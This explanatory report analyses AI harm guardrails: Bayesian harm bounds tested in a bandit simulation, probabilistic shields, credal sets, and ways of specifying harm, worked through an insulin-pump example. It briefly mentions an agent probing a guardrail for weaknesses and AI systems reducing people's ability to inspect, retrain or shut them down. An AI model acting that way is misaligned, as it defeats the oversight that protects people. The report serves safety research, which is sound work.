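| Cautious theory | Similar to the cautious set with low α | Similar to the cautious set with low α |

The cheating guardrail always knows the true risk, so its deaths at C = 0.1 do not come from misjudging it. If every pull had a 10% risk, the chance of surviving 25 pulls would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so the agent would die in about 93% of episodes. The researchers use this calculation to explain the high death rate, but it is a worst case, because no arm in the revised version has a risk of exactly 10%. The riskiest arms that pass have an average payoff of 2 and a risk of 1.8%, which limits the chance of death in an episode to 36%. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a limit of about 1 in 2,500 per pull.

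*G-CARB* (2026), which studies how to limit harm from AI agents over a whole run, gives a sharper version of this problem. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps per run, and the last step is harmful in half of its runs. No run has harm in more than 1% of its steps, yet half of the runs end in harm. A guard that cannot tell harmful last steps from harmless ones must block at least 98% of both to keep the risk per run to 1%.

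Even a guardrail with full information reduces reward in the bandit. At C = 0.1, it forbids every arm with a mean reward above 2, while the best arm averages about 4.1. The other guardrails reduce reward further because of uncertainty.

The cautious set did not clearly outperform simple averaging at any intermediate α. This is partly because the simulation draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, so the averaged risk is correct over many episodes. If the averaging guardrail allows only pulls with a risk of at most 0.1%, at most 2.5% of episodes can end in an explosion. A cautious bound is more useful when the true hypothesis has a low prior probability, as with the pump's faulty sensor. A fairer comparison would have included episodes whose hidden vectors came from a different distribution.

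### Too cautious or too trusting

The uniform prior gives the true vector a probability of 1/1,024, so by Proposition 4.5 the bound holds throughout an episode with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. If α is 0.001 or more, this value is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee needs an α below about 0.0001.

With α that low, the cautious set contains all 1,024 vectors before the first pull. For each arm, one of these vectors has a one for every feature of the arm, so the guardrail has to count every feature toward the reward. At C = 0.1 and a threshold of 4.1, only arms with at most two features pass. In 57% of episodes no arm passes, and the episode ends before the agent pulls an arm. At C = 0.01, this happens in about 90% of episodes.

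The cautious-theory guardrail has the same problem. When all vectors are equally probable, the vector with the largest product is the one that predicts the most harm.

If the agent can start, pulling arms distinguishes the true vector from the others slowly. When two vectors predict average payoffs one point apart for the same arm, it takes about five pulls of that arm on average for the evidence to favour the true vector by ten to one, and about 18 to favour it by 10,000 to one. An episode has only 25 pulls, so many wrong vectors can still be in the set when it ends. The guardrail also blocks the pulls that would be most informative about the arms it flags as too risky.

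A large α causes the opposite problem. While all vectors are equally probable, the cautious set contains only about 1/α vectors (ten for α = 0.1, one for α = 1), chosen by the tie-breaking rule. If those vectors are wrong, the guardrail gives little protection.

### How often the bound held

In a separate test, the agent chose arms at random for 10,000 episodes with no guardrail and no deaths, and the researchers checked how often the cautious set's bound was at least as high as the true risk. At large α, this happened far more often than the formula guarantees, but the high success rate came from less dangerous arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low.

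Suppose an arm has six features, and the hidden vector marks four of them. Before any pulls, a random vector marks three of the six on average, and it marks three or fewer with probability 66%. A guardrail that relies on one such vector will therefore usually underestimate this arm's payoff and risk. Evidence corrects this slowly, because 25 random pulls give each arm only two or three. For arms that pay less than their features suggest, the same tendency towards the average makes the guardrail overestimate the risk. These overestimates are safe and count as successes for the bound.

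A guardrail exists to stop dangerous actions, so a success rate averaged over all actions is a poor measure of how well it works. A developer testing a harm bound should report the success rate separately for the riskiest actions.

The test also measured the bound on an agent that no guardrail had restricted. Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that blocking an agent's actions can change what it proposes next, so runs recorded without a guardrail may not show how often the guardrail will miss harm or block harmless actions once it is in use. In the bandit, a guardrail would determine which arms the agent could learn about, so the posterior would develop differently. Ray also shows that a guardrail may qualify for a statistical certificate only if it blocks everything, much like the cautious set at low α.

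### What the simulation leaves out

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the results as consistent with the theory and the settings as toy ones in which the Bayesian calculations can be exact. This exactness removes most of the difficulties discussed so far. With only 1,024 theories, no mode can be missed, and the computer finds the most alarming theory in the cautious set by checking every one. The hidden vector is always among the theories, and stating it takes ten bits, compared with about 2,000 for the pump simulators.

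Harm is also easy to define here, because an explosion occurs whenever the reward exceeds a fixed threshold. The agent does not look for weaknesses in the guardrail, and an arm's risk does not depend on earlier pulls, whereas an insulin dose affects how dangerous the next one is.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature on the safety of learned world models and found that accurate prediction alone does not make a system safe. They trace failures through six stages: data, memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. The bandit agent sees the features without error, remembers everything and carries out every action as planned, and is uncertain only about which vector is true.

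### Learning from a mentor

The researchers leave the problem of overcaution open and suggest using a mentor like the one in Cohen and Hutter's work. In the bandit, enough pulls of an arm would eventually correct any false alarm about it, but data cannot correct a false prediction that an action is fatal when nobody has yet taken that action.

A mentor could supply the pulls that the guardrail forbids. Suppose an arm has five features but pays only 1 on average, and a guardrail with α = 0.0001 forbids it. If a mentor pulls the arm five times and the rewards average 1, any vector that predicts a payoff of 3 becomes about 22,000 times less probable than one that predicts 1. That vector and those that predict more drop out of the cautious set, and the guardrail allows the arm at C = 0.1. But unless the mentor knows in advance that the arm is safe, the risk only passes from the agent to a person,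 and an arm that pays 4 has a 46% chance of exploding on the first pull.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops the idea further with a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty about the world makes pursuing its goal risky. One theorem shows that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. Another shows that, while the agent is optimising on its own, it does not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has caused it. For the pump, such an event might be blood sugar below 54 mg/dL. An advantage of this protection is that nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. But it lapses for an event once a mentor has caused it, and nurses sometimes do cause low blood sugar. The agent's prior is also too broad to compute exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations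 to future work.

### Shields on learned models

The closest later experiments come from reinforcement learning, where a shield blocks actions that would make it impossible to stay safe with sufficient probability. Unlike the bandit's guardrails, a shield accounts for what may happen many steps later. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that most shielding methods make the strong assumption that the environment's behavior is known. Delgrange likewise observes that existing methods either need an accurate model or do not scale to large problems.

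*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes part of this assumption. Its algorithm samples the environment and learns a set of possible probabilities for each move between states. The shield then requires the safety condition to hold with a chosen probability in the worst case within this set. The paper proves that the shield allows every policy that meets this requirement and no others, so it is no more cautious than the set requires. In experiments, the shields kept agents safe in environments whose probabilities were initially unknown, and rewards recovered strongly as samples increased.

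This recovery makes sense because more samples narrow the range of possible risks. By the same reasoning as for the self-driving car, 30 tries of a move without an accident limit its risk only to about 10%, and 3,000 tries limit it to about 0.1%. But someone has to make those tries, which may be dangerous.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore build the shield while the agent is still exploring. The shield can be conservative at first and adapts as the estimated probabilities become more precise. The two difficulties they identify are deciding when to recompute the shield and how much safety to give up for exploration. The bandit's cautious-set guardrail involves a similar choice, but its α is fixed from the start.

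An alternative is to learn the risk directly, without a complete model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely, using safety signals that each cover only one step. In simulated navigation tasks, training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step at a time, and the agents performed equally well. This method addresses the problem of small risks adding up, but its safety depends on the accuracy of the network's estimates.

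None of these three experiments compares rival theories of how the world works. Two of them learn a model by estimating the probabilities of moving between states, which would not reveal that the state description omits something important, such as the pump patient's afternoon run.

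## Bayesian posteriors and credal sets

The harm bounds described so far start from a posterior, which gives every theory a probability. ARIA's programme aimed for world models that could also leave some possibilities without probabilities. In the revised plan, Dalrymple asks for a modelling language that handles both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty within one "monad", a term from programming theory. Here it means a single rule for chaining uncertain steps, so that joining two models gives a model of the same kind.

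### Why probabilities were not enough

The main reason, given in an appendix to the plan, is that some ranges of possibilities have no natural probability distribution, or even a natural way to call all their members equally likely. Where a uniform distribution exists, it can depend on the scale. Suppose doctors know only that one unit of insulin lowers the pump patient's blood sugar by between 20 and 100 mg/dL. If all values in that range are equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the drop exceeds 60. Doctors could also express this as the number of units needed to lower blood sugar by 100 mg/dL, which lies between 1 and 5. If all those values are equally likely, the chance of a drop above 60 is only 17%, and no evidence favours one figure over the other.

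*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) applies a related philosophical argument to cosmology, citing James Joyce's view that beliefs should be no more definite than the evidence for them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues on practical grounds that precise probabilities are unreliable when data are scarce or conflicting.

A model without any probabilities would be just as unhelpful. If a large sensor error were possible but had no probability, the verifier would have to assume one at every reading, and no controller could pass. Engineers have records of sensor noise, so they can give it a distribution. The plan therefore needs both kinds of uncertainty. It adds a third, partiality, for calculations that never finish, and represents it by letting the outcome probabilities add up to less than one.

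Dalrymple notes that two groups had already arrived independently at almost the same mathematical structure. Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli reached it while studying computer programs, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel reached it in AI safety research while developing infra-Bayesianism, which extends Bayesian learning to hypotheses that are sets of distributions.

### Upper and lower probabilities

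Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), defines a credal set as a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its boundary. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes that using a set with one member reduces to ordinary expected utility, while the set of all distributions represents complete ignorance.

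The three theories about the large correcting dose give several possible credal sets. Normal clearance had a posterior of 0.90 and predicted a 0.1% chance of a dangerous low, slow clearance had a posterior of 0.08 and predicted 5%, and the faulty sensor had a posterior of 0.02 and predicted 60%.

| Credal set | Lower probability of a low | Upper probability of a low |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior alone | 0.0169 | 0.0169 |
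| The posterior with 10% contamination by any mixture of the three theories | 0.0153 | 0.0752 |
| The posterior with 10% contamination by any distribution at all | 0.0152 | 0.1152 |
| All mixtures of the three theories | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| All distributions | 0 | 1 |

With contamination, the posterior keeps 90% of the weight and the remaining 10% can go anywhere within the stated limits. In the second row, the worst case puts that 10% on the faulty sensor, which gives 0.9 × 0.0169 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.075. The third row allows for unlisted mechanisms, as long as they deserve no more than 10% of the weight.

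The usual decision rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. Kosoy motivates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball of the chosen colour is drawn. Most people will pay less to bet on the second urn, whichever colour they choose. No single probability of drawing red explains this, because the expected values of the red and black bets on an urn would add up to $100, so they couldn't both be below $50. If the chance of red in the second urn can lie anywhere from 40% to 60%, the worst-case value of either bet is $40. In a safety guarantee, the upper probability of harm plays the same role as this worst-case value.

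### People who do not come with probabilities

Dalrymple and colleagues use sets mainly for human behaviour. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. Instead, they use nondeterminism in the computer science sense, where a machine may follow any of several branches that have no assigned probabilities. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person, some of which may involve chance. The verifier has to check the specification for every combination of one behaviour per person.

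Suppose the pump gives insulin before dinner, and the patient then either eats or skips the meal. The chance of dangerously low blood sugar is 0.1% if she eats and 10% if she doesn't. The verifier checks both cases and reports 10%. If a nurse also may or may not respond to the pump's alarm, the verifier has four combinations to check.

Scientist AI would instead weigh theories of how the patient behaves. If her records suggest that she skips 2% of her dinners, the average risk is about 0.3%. If the cautious set (the theories still plausible enough to count) includes one in which she skips 5%, the harm bound is about 0.6%. If her habits stay the same, both numbers are far more informative than the 10% figure. But she might skip dinner more often once she trusts the pump, just as drivers may change their behaviour around autonomous cars.

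Kosoy describes a similar problem in which an algorithm sets the traffic lights on the roads from a neighbourhood to the beach and to the cinema. She assumes that the average total number of trips is constant but unknown, and leaves open how residents divide those trips. The division may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves, and it may change abruptly when a red light gets too long. The model still rules out most patterns of traffic without predicting the residents' choices.

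The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide what the set includes. A patient could inject a dangerous amount of insulin from a separate pen, and every controller fails if the set includes that behaviour. Dalrymple's example specification partly addresses this by counting harm only for choices of the unknowns in which the person would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This excludes the dangerous injection, but not a smaller one that is harmless alone and dangerous when combined with the pump's dose. To exclude the smaller injection, the engineers would have to declare it impossible, which is a stronger claim than giving it a low prior.

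### Turning a posterior into a credal set

A posterior can produce a credal set in a simple way. The designers take the theories in the cautious set and admit every mixture of them. For one proposed dose, the upper probability of harm then equals the cautious-set bound:

upper probability of harm = highest probability of harm under any theory in the cautious set

A mixture's probability of harm is a weighted average of its theories' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The credal set also contains the theory with the highest probability of harm, so the maximum is reached. With the cut-off for admitting a theory set at α = 0.05, the cautious set contains normal and slow clearance. Every mixture of the two gives a risk between 0.1% and 5%, and both methods report 5%.

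Kosoy points out that, in general, adding all the mixtures to a set doesn't change any action's worst-case expected reward. *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty* (2022) notes that a credal set generated from finitely many distributions over finitely many states has only finitely many extreme points. Here each extreme point is one of the cautious theories, so the verifier only needs to check those.

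If α is small enough, the converted set keeps the guarantee from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that the probability of ever excluding the true theory is at most δ. Experts who draw up a set by hand usually have no comparable bound. But the converted set still depends on the prior, which helped determine which theories it includes. It therefore loses the main advantage of credal sets, which is that they need no prior over theories.

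The other methods also require a choice like that of α. Contamination needs a percentage, and a hand-drawn set needs a boundary. α is easier to discuss because it has a formula, but the formula requires a guess about the prior of a theory that nobody has identified. A boundary such as "the patient eats between 0 and 120 grams" is easier for a doctor to criticise.

### What the conversion loses

The credal set no longer records that normal clearance is 45 times as probable as the faulty sensor. The difference in probability matters when withholding the dose is also dangerous. Suppose both kinds of harm are equally bad, and the chance of dangerously high blood sugar without the dose is 10% under normal clearance, 2% under slow clearance and zero if the sensor is faulty.

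| Method | Risk with the dose | Risk without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 1.7% | 9.2% | Give the dose |
| Upper probability with 10% contamination by the three theories | 7.5% | 9.2% | Give the dose |
| Upper probability over all mixtures | 60% | 10% | Withhold it |

The last method lets a theory with a 2% posterior determine the choice. If the normal theory is true, the patient faces a 10% risk to avoid a 0.1% risk. If the sensor is faulty, the same choice saves her from a 60% risk. A supporter of credal sets would say the 2% came from a questionable prior. The reply is that an unreliable 2% is still better evidence than no number, especially if thousands of similar sensors have been in use.

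*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* describes a less demanding principle, under which a rational person must prefer one action to another if it has the higher expected value under every member of the set. That principle doesn't settle whether to give the dose, which is better under normal clearance and worse under the other two theories. The pump still has to do something, so it would need a default for such cases.

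Dalrymple's plan also cites a compromise by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung that keeps a weight for each distribution in the set. Their rule multiplies each distribution's weight by an action's regret, which is how much worse the action is than the best available one under that distribution, and picks the action whose largest product is smallest. If the weights are the posteriors divided by the highest posterior, the largest weighted regret is about 1.3 percentage points for giving the dose and 9.9 for withholding it. The rule therefore favours giving the dose, as the average does, but it needs the weights that the conversion removes.

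### More than one decision

The two bounds are equal for one dose at a time. Suppose one theory is that the patient is more sensitive to insulin in the morning, and another is that she is more sensitive in the evening. A large dose carries a 5% risk of a low in the sensitive half of the day and 0.1% in the other half. If she gets one such dose in each half, the chance of at least one low is about 5.1% under either theory.

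The formal world model of Dalrymple and colleagues returns a set of distributions for each state and action. A verifier that takes the worst distribution at every step will use the morning theory in the morning and the evening theory in the evening, which gives a risk of 9.75%. This is a valid upper bound, but it is nearly twice the risk under either theory. Engineers can avoid this overestimate by making the theory part of the state, so that the verifier chooses the worst theory once and keeps it. The step-by-step method is right for a condition that can change between doses, such as illness.

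Suppose instead that the patient needs only one large dose, and the pump can give it at either time. The dose's upper risk is 5% at each time. If the pump picks the time by tossing a coin, the risk is 2.55% under either theory. Kosoy observes that a random choice can be strictly better than any fixed choice under a credal set, which never happens with a single prior. With a limit of 3%, a verifier that checks the controller's whole policy could therefore approve the coin toss, while a guardrail that checks each dose after the toss would block the dose. Anyone who combines LawZero's run-time check with a proof about the policy has to decide whether the limit applies to the risk of the whole policy or to the risk of each dose after the toss.

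Joining models together is also difficult because the same pieces can give different credal sets depending on their order. Suppose a faulty sensor is equally likely to read too high or too low, and the patient may or may not have a snack. If it reads too high, the pump gives too much insulin, and her blood sugar falls too low unless she snacks. If it reads too low, the pump gives too little, and her blood sugar rises dangerously if she snacks. If she decides before the reading, the chance of harm is 50% whatever she does. If she can decide afterwards, it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

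Dalrymple lists this dependence on order among the plan's open problems, calls it very inconvenient for probabilistic programming, and asks whether naming the variables could remove it. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) presents a programming language that names each source of Knightian uncertainty, so the order no longer matters when two pieces of a program share no names. The paper also finds that existing software can compile both kinds of choice the same way and needs to treat them differently only when calculating the answer. This makes credal sets more practical for a verifier, but the modeller still has to represent who knows what. If the patient can see the reading, the model needs one variable for her snack when the reading is high and another for when it is low, or it will understate the risk.

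Posteriors avoid the problem of order because probabilities multiply in any order, but they need theories about how the parts are connected. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components. If each fails at most once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million uses. A credal set that makes no assumption about the connection has an upper probability of 1 in 1,000, since the two might always fail together. A posterior can give a figure in between. If it assigns a 1% chance to moisture disabling both components whenever it disables one, and otherwise treats the failures as independent, the average probability that both fail is about 1 in 91,000. That figure is useful only if the 1% is roughly right.

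### Learning from new evidence

Posteriors have a clear advantage over credal sets when data arrive. The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every combination of prior and likelihood, as *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) describes in an account of credal Bayesian deep learning. For example, the earlier finger-prick test agrees with the sensor 90% of the time if clearance is normal or slow, and 10% of the time if the sensor is faulty.

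| Starting point | Risk before the test | Risk after one agreeing test |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Upper probability with 10% contamination by the three theories | 7.5% | 1.4% |
| Upper probability over all mixtures | 60% | 60% |

The figure in the last row would stay at 60% even after a thousand agreeing tests, because one member of that set gives the faulty sensor a probability of 1, and Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 1. Updating a set that includes every mixture therefore gives no information about which theory is right.

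For this reason, the system should update the posterior after each observation and then form a new credal set from it. With α = 0.009, one agreeing test then lowers the bound from 60% to 5%, as in the earlier example. If the system had formed the credal set first and updated that instead, the bound would still be 60%. Lowering the bound this quickly carries a risk, because a faulty sensor sometimes passes the test.

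New evidence can even make a credal set less informative, an effect statisticians call dilation. In the snack example, the sensor reads too high with probability 50%. Suppose the patient chose whether to have a snack without seeing the reading, and the doctor then learns that she came to harm. In that case the reading was too high only if she had no snack, and no probability is available for that, so the 50% widens to a range from 0% to 100%. The range widens just as much if the doctor learns that she came to no harm.

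Another problem with worst-case planning is that the best plan before an observation may no longer look best afterwards. Infra-Bayesianism addresses this by adding a number, called an offset, to each distribution. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that this makes the theory's basic objects more general than credal sets. The offset carries forward the value at stake in the branches the observation excluded, which keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

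Kosoy's thesis shows that an agent can learn with credal sets if it has several to choose from. In one example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. Formulas with unknown parameters predict two of the patient's three symptoms, and the third is too poorly understood to model. Each hypothesis is a credal set that fixes the parameters and leaves the third symptom open. The doctor learns which hypothesis is right without having to learn how the third symptom works.

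She proves that total regret over N rounds grows roughly as the square root of N, so a hundred times as many rounds make the average regret per round about ten times smaller. Regret here is measured against the best result the agent could guarantee in the worst case if it knew the credal sets, which is a lower standard than the best possible result. The bound also gives no protection while the agent learns. Her algorithm explores by trying options that might turn out to have high rewards, whereas a guardrail has to reject any option that might be very harmful.

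### If the truth is not on the list

The cautious-set guarantee requires a countable list of theories and a positive prior on the true one. If a patient's clearance rate can take any value in a range, a smooth prior gives each exact value a probability of zero, so the guarantee provides no assurance unless designers round the rates to a grid. A credal set can include the whole range without rounding.

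A credal set can also contain the truth when no single theory describes it. Suppose the sensor is faulty on one day in ten and accurate otherwise, but its condition is permanent under all three theories. On a random day, the dose then carries a risk of about 6.1%, a mixture of 60% and 0.1%. The set of all mixtures contains this one, and its upper probability of 60% bounds the risk. The posterior does worse because one finger-prick a day would disagree with the sensor only 18% of the time, so the evidence favours normal clearance. After about seven tests, the faulty-sensor theory typically has a posterior below one in a million. The cautious set drops it and gives a bound of 5%, which is too low on average and twelve times too low on a day when the sensor is faulty.

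But a set chosen by hand fails in the same way if it leaves out something important. If the pump's valve is stuck open and nobody thought of that, the true risk is 100%, and every mixture of the three theories gives a much lower figure.

Credal sets are most useful for theories that are deliberately incomplete. The earlier theory that the patient clears insulin slowly gave a risk of 1 in 1,000 only because it averaged over whether she had been running. If the theory leaves that open, it gives a range from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 50, and the verifier uses 1 in 50 without an estimate of how often she runs. This would solve part of the problem that LawZero's partial theories create for harm bounds. It works only when the theory leaves few details open, because the upper probability of harm approaches 1 if it also leaves open every snack, illness and sensor error.

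### Which is more cautious

Neither method is always more cautious. With α = 0.1, the cautious set gave a lower risk estimate than the plain average, and a credal set made from it would do the same. Including all three theories gives a bound of 60%.

Credal sets are easier to justify when people or agents can change their behaviour in response to the system. An agent looking for weaknesses in a guardrail may find a rare situation that averaging treats as negligible, and users may change their habits after data collection ends. A proof that covers every behaviour in the set still holds in those cases. When a fixed mechanism keeps producing data, as with insulin clearance, the case for posteriors is stronger. They use the evidence sooner and allow safe actions that a worst-case rule would block because of a theory the data have almost ruled out.

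The two can work together in one model, as Dalrymple's single framework was meant to allow. Suppose skipping dinner raises the risk of the large dose from 0.1% to 2% under normal clearance, from 5% to 20% under slow clearance, and from 60% to 80% with a faulty sensor. Averaged over the posterior, the risk is 1.7% if the patient eats and 5% if she doesn't. A verifier would report 5% if it averaged over the theories and took the worst case over her behaviour, and 80% if it took the worst case over both.

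Scientist AI could supply the two averages, because LawZero's Predictor can answer questions that assume a particular behaviour. Replacing the average over theories with 10% contamination by the same three theories would raise the 5% to 12.5%. The engineers would still have to decide which uncertainties to give probabilities, and that decision can change. After five years of reliable meal records, a doctor might reasonably give the skipped dinners a probability, if the new pump has not changed how the patient eats.

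## Defining harm in ordinary language or in formal logic

All the calculations so far assumed one harm, the pump patient's blood sugar falling below 54 mg/dL or a similar threshold. Few harms have a numerical threshold. If the pump's manufacturer added a chat assistant to answer patients' questions, it would want the assistant never to give harmful advice, but no verifier could check this until someone had decided what counts as harmful. Under ARIA's plan, people would write the safety specification in mathematics, with help from AI. Bengio would have them describe the harm in words and leave the AI uncertain about what the words mean.

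### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from 0 to 7 by the same criterion as world models. The pump examples are additions.

| Level | Specification | Example for the insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody has defined what the pump must avoid |
| 1 | The intuitions and preferences of a pool of human judges | Doctors look over a day of doses and decide whether it seems safe |
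| 2 | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A language model applies the rule "never harm the patient" |
| 3 | Hand-written formulas for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a reading below 54 mg/dL |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks tying some human concepts to physical states | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance per day that the patient becomes confused, where a network recognises confusion from speech |
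| 5 | Formulas that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have audited | AI-written formulas for lows, highs and alarms that doctors have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety properties | Specialists' formulas for every way the pump could injure someone |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The pump's duties follow from a full account of human wishes |

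By these definitions, ARIA's gatekeeper is at Level 3 when people write the formulas and at Level 5 when AI drafts them for audit. It can stay at these levels because it has to cover only one narrow field at a time.

Scientist AI starts at Level 2, since a neural network interprets a description in words. It can come closer to Level 4 because the harmful event H in the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues may combine several statements with "and" and "not". Designers can then make the logic explicit and leave only the meaning of each statement to the network. A higher level is not always a better fit. A Level 3 formula can cover unsafe blood sugar, but nobody knows how to write one for bad advice.

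### Checking a formula

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications in probabilistic computation tree logic, which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. The Level 3 example looks like this:

P≤0.001 [ F≤288 low ]

F means "at some point in the future", and the 288 limits this to the next 288 steps, which is one day for the pump. The whole formula requires the probability of a low within a day to be at most 1 in 1,000.

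Suppose the engineers' model has three states: normal, falling and low. Under the controller's doses, a patient in the normal state moves to falling with probability 1 in 100 at each step. From falling, she moves to low with probability 3 in 10,000 and otherwise returns to normal. The verifier works backwards from the end of the day. With no steps left, the chance of a low is 1 from the low state and 0 from the other two. With one step left, it is 0.0003 from falling and still 0 from normal. With two steps left, it is 0.01 × 0.0003 from normal, or 3 in a million. After 288 steps, the chance for a patient who starts the day in the normal state is about 0.00085, so the controller passes. If the chance of moving from falling to low were 4 in 10,000, the result would be about 0.0011 and the controller would fail.

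Anyone with the model can repeat this calculation without using judgement, but somebody had to use judgement to choose the 54 mg/dL threshold and to decide that a five-minute dip counts as much as three hours of unconsciousness. To treat the two differently, the engineers would have to add a count of consecutive low readings to the model's states and write a new formula.

### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

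*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* represents harm as a variable H that is 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. In the simplest version, the probability of harm has two parts:

probability of harm = sum over possible next states of (probability of the state under the theory) × (probability that the state counts as harm)

Suppose a dose has a 1% chance of taking the patient to 50 mg/dL and a 10% chance of taking her to 60. The description of harm certainly covers 50 and has a 30% chance of covering 60. The probability of harm is then 1% + 10% × 30%, or 4%. Three-quarters of this comes from uncertainty about what the description means. The paper assumes that somebody has described the harm, possibly in ordinary language, and that the posterior over theories includes this uncertainty. A theory therefore has to cover both how the patient's body works and what the description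 means.

Bengio would have the AI consider every plausible interpretation of harm in light of all of human culture. People could first clarify in words which harms they care about, through a democratic process or with a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He rejects training a network on thousands of examples labelled harmful or harmless, because it could easily overfit the labels. If the labelled answers about fasting all happened to be bad, for instance, the network might learn to flag the word "fasting".

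The Declaration has broad support, but it would leave much to interpretation. It protects liberty, security of person and access to medical care without ranking them, and it sets no acceptable probability of violating them. A patient who insists on a risky fast exercises one of these rights in a way that conflicts with another.

The July paper's examples of H are also imprecise. One is that the system has taken actions that meaningfully reduce people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. Another is that it has concentrated economic, computational or political resources in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. Someone still has to decide what counts as a meaningful reduction and how to add up political and computational resources.

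### One answer and three meanings of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot to show how hard words like "harmful" are to formalise. Whether the chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people sometimes disagree about whether a person was harmed at all. Forbidding the chatbot to give advice it believes is harmful doesn't help much, because nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black-box model.

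Suppose the pump patient tells the chat assistant that she will fast for 24 hours and asks how to adjust her background insulin. The assistant drafts a sensible answer. The table gives three possible meanings of "harmful", with invented risks, and two rules for deciding whether to send the answer. One rule blocks any answer with a risk above 1%. The other, LawZero's, compares the risk of answering with the risk of staying silent, and is set here to block answers that roughly double the risk.

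| Meaning of "harmful" | Risk if the assistant answers | Risk if it stays silent | Limit of 1% | Comparison with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient has a dangerous low | 2% | 6% | Block | Allow |
| The answer causes a low that she would otherwise have avoided | 0.3% | 0% | Allow | Block |
| The patient develops an eating disorder | 8% | 3% | Block | Block |

If harm means any dangerous low, a rule that compares the answer with silence allows the answer, because silence leaves her to guess at the settings. If harm means only a low caused by the answer, silence carries no risk of harm, so any risk from answering counts as an enormous increase in the odds. A definition that already compares the answer with silence should therefore not be combined with a rule that makes the same comparison.

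The guardrail is uncertain which meaning its designers intended. Suppose it gives the three meanings probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, in the order of the table. The weighted average risk is then about 2.7% with the answer and 3.6% without it, so the guardrail allows the answer, even though two meanings with a combined probability of 50% would each have blocked it. Bengio and colleagues expect a dangerous interpretation to push the guardrail towards withholding an answer as long as the system takes that interpretation into account. The eating-disorder meaning pushes that way here, but too weakly to change the decision.

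A guardrail could instead block an answer if it would be harmful under any plausible meaning of "harm". This protects the patient from an eating disorder but triples her risk of a dangerous low, so interpreting the word cautiously does not always keep people safe.

Blood sugar readings cannot determine which of the three meanings is right, since every possible reading fits all three. Evidence about how people use the word "harmful" is more relevant, but the July paper limits how much it can establish. The paper treats "Red is the best color" as an invalid statement, because it has no definite truth value, and would replace it with a statement about someone's preference. It takes the same approach to contested moral claims and does not promise convergence to moral truth. Its accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

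"This advice is harmful" may not be a claim the AI can get right or wrong. It could become one if the designers defined harm as whatever a named group of people would judge harmful, because the AI would then be predicting the group's verdict. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly mention that a specification could refer to how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. The designers would have to choose the group, and diabetes nurses might well judge the fasting answer differently from psychiatrists.

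### The black-box interpreter

Level 2 ranks below all the formal levels because nobody can inspect how the AI interprets the words. If a language model interprets "harm" as excluding eating disorders, an auditor sees only a low number. A formula leaves less room for this error, because a doctor who reads "below 54 mg/dL" can object to it.

Bengio's original idea answered part of this objection. He proposed that the AI learn to interpret sentences as formal random variables, with a probability distribution over the possible interpretations. People could read the most likely interpretations, and a verifier could check a controller against each. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* refers to this proposal and lists translating natural-language safety rules into variables among its open problems. The July 2026 design dropped the formal interpretations, so an auditor has less to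 inspect. A sentence now names its own variable, and Bengio and colleagues expect the evidence around it, including paraphrases, measurements and contradictions, to give it the intended meaning.

They do propose tests. Developers could put the same question in different words or in another language and see whether the probability changes. If the Predictor gives a 2% chance that "the advice injured the patient" and a 9% chance that "the patient was hurt because she followed the advice", it has no stable concept of harm. Developers could also compare a statement with a report that somebody made it. These tests take little effort and are worth doing, but a network that ignores eating disorders in every wording and language would pass them all.

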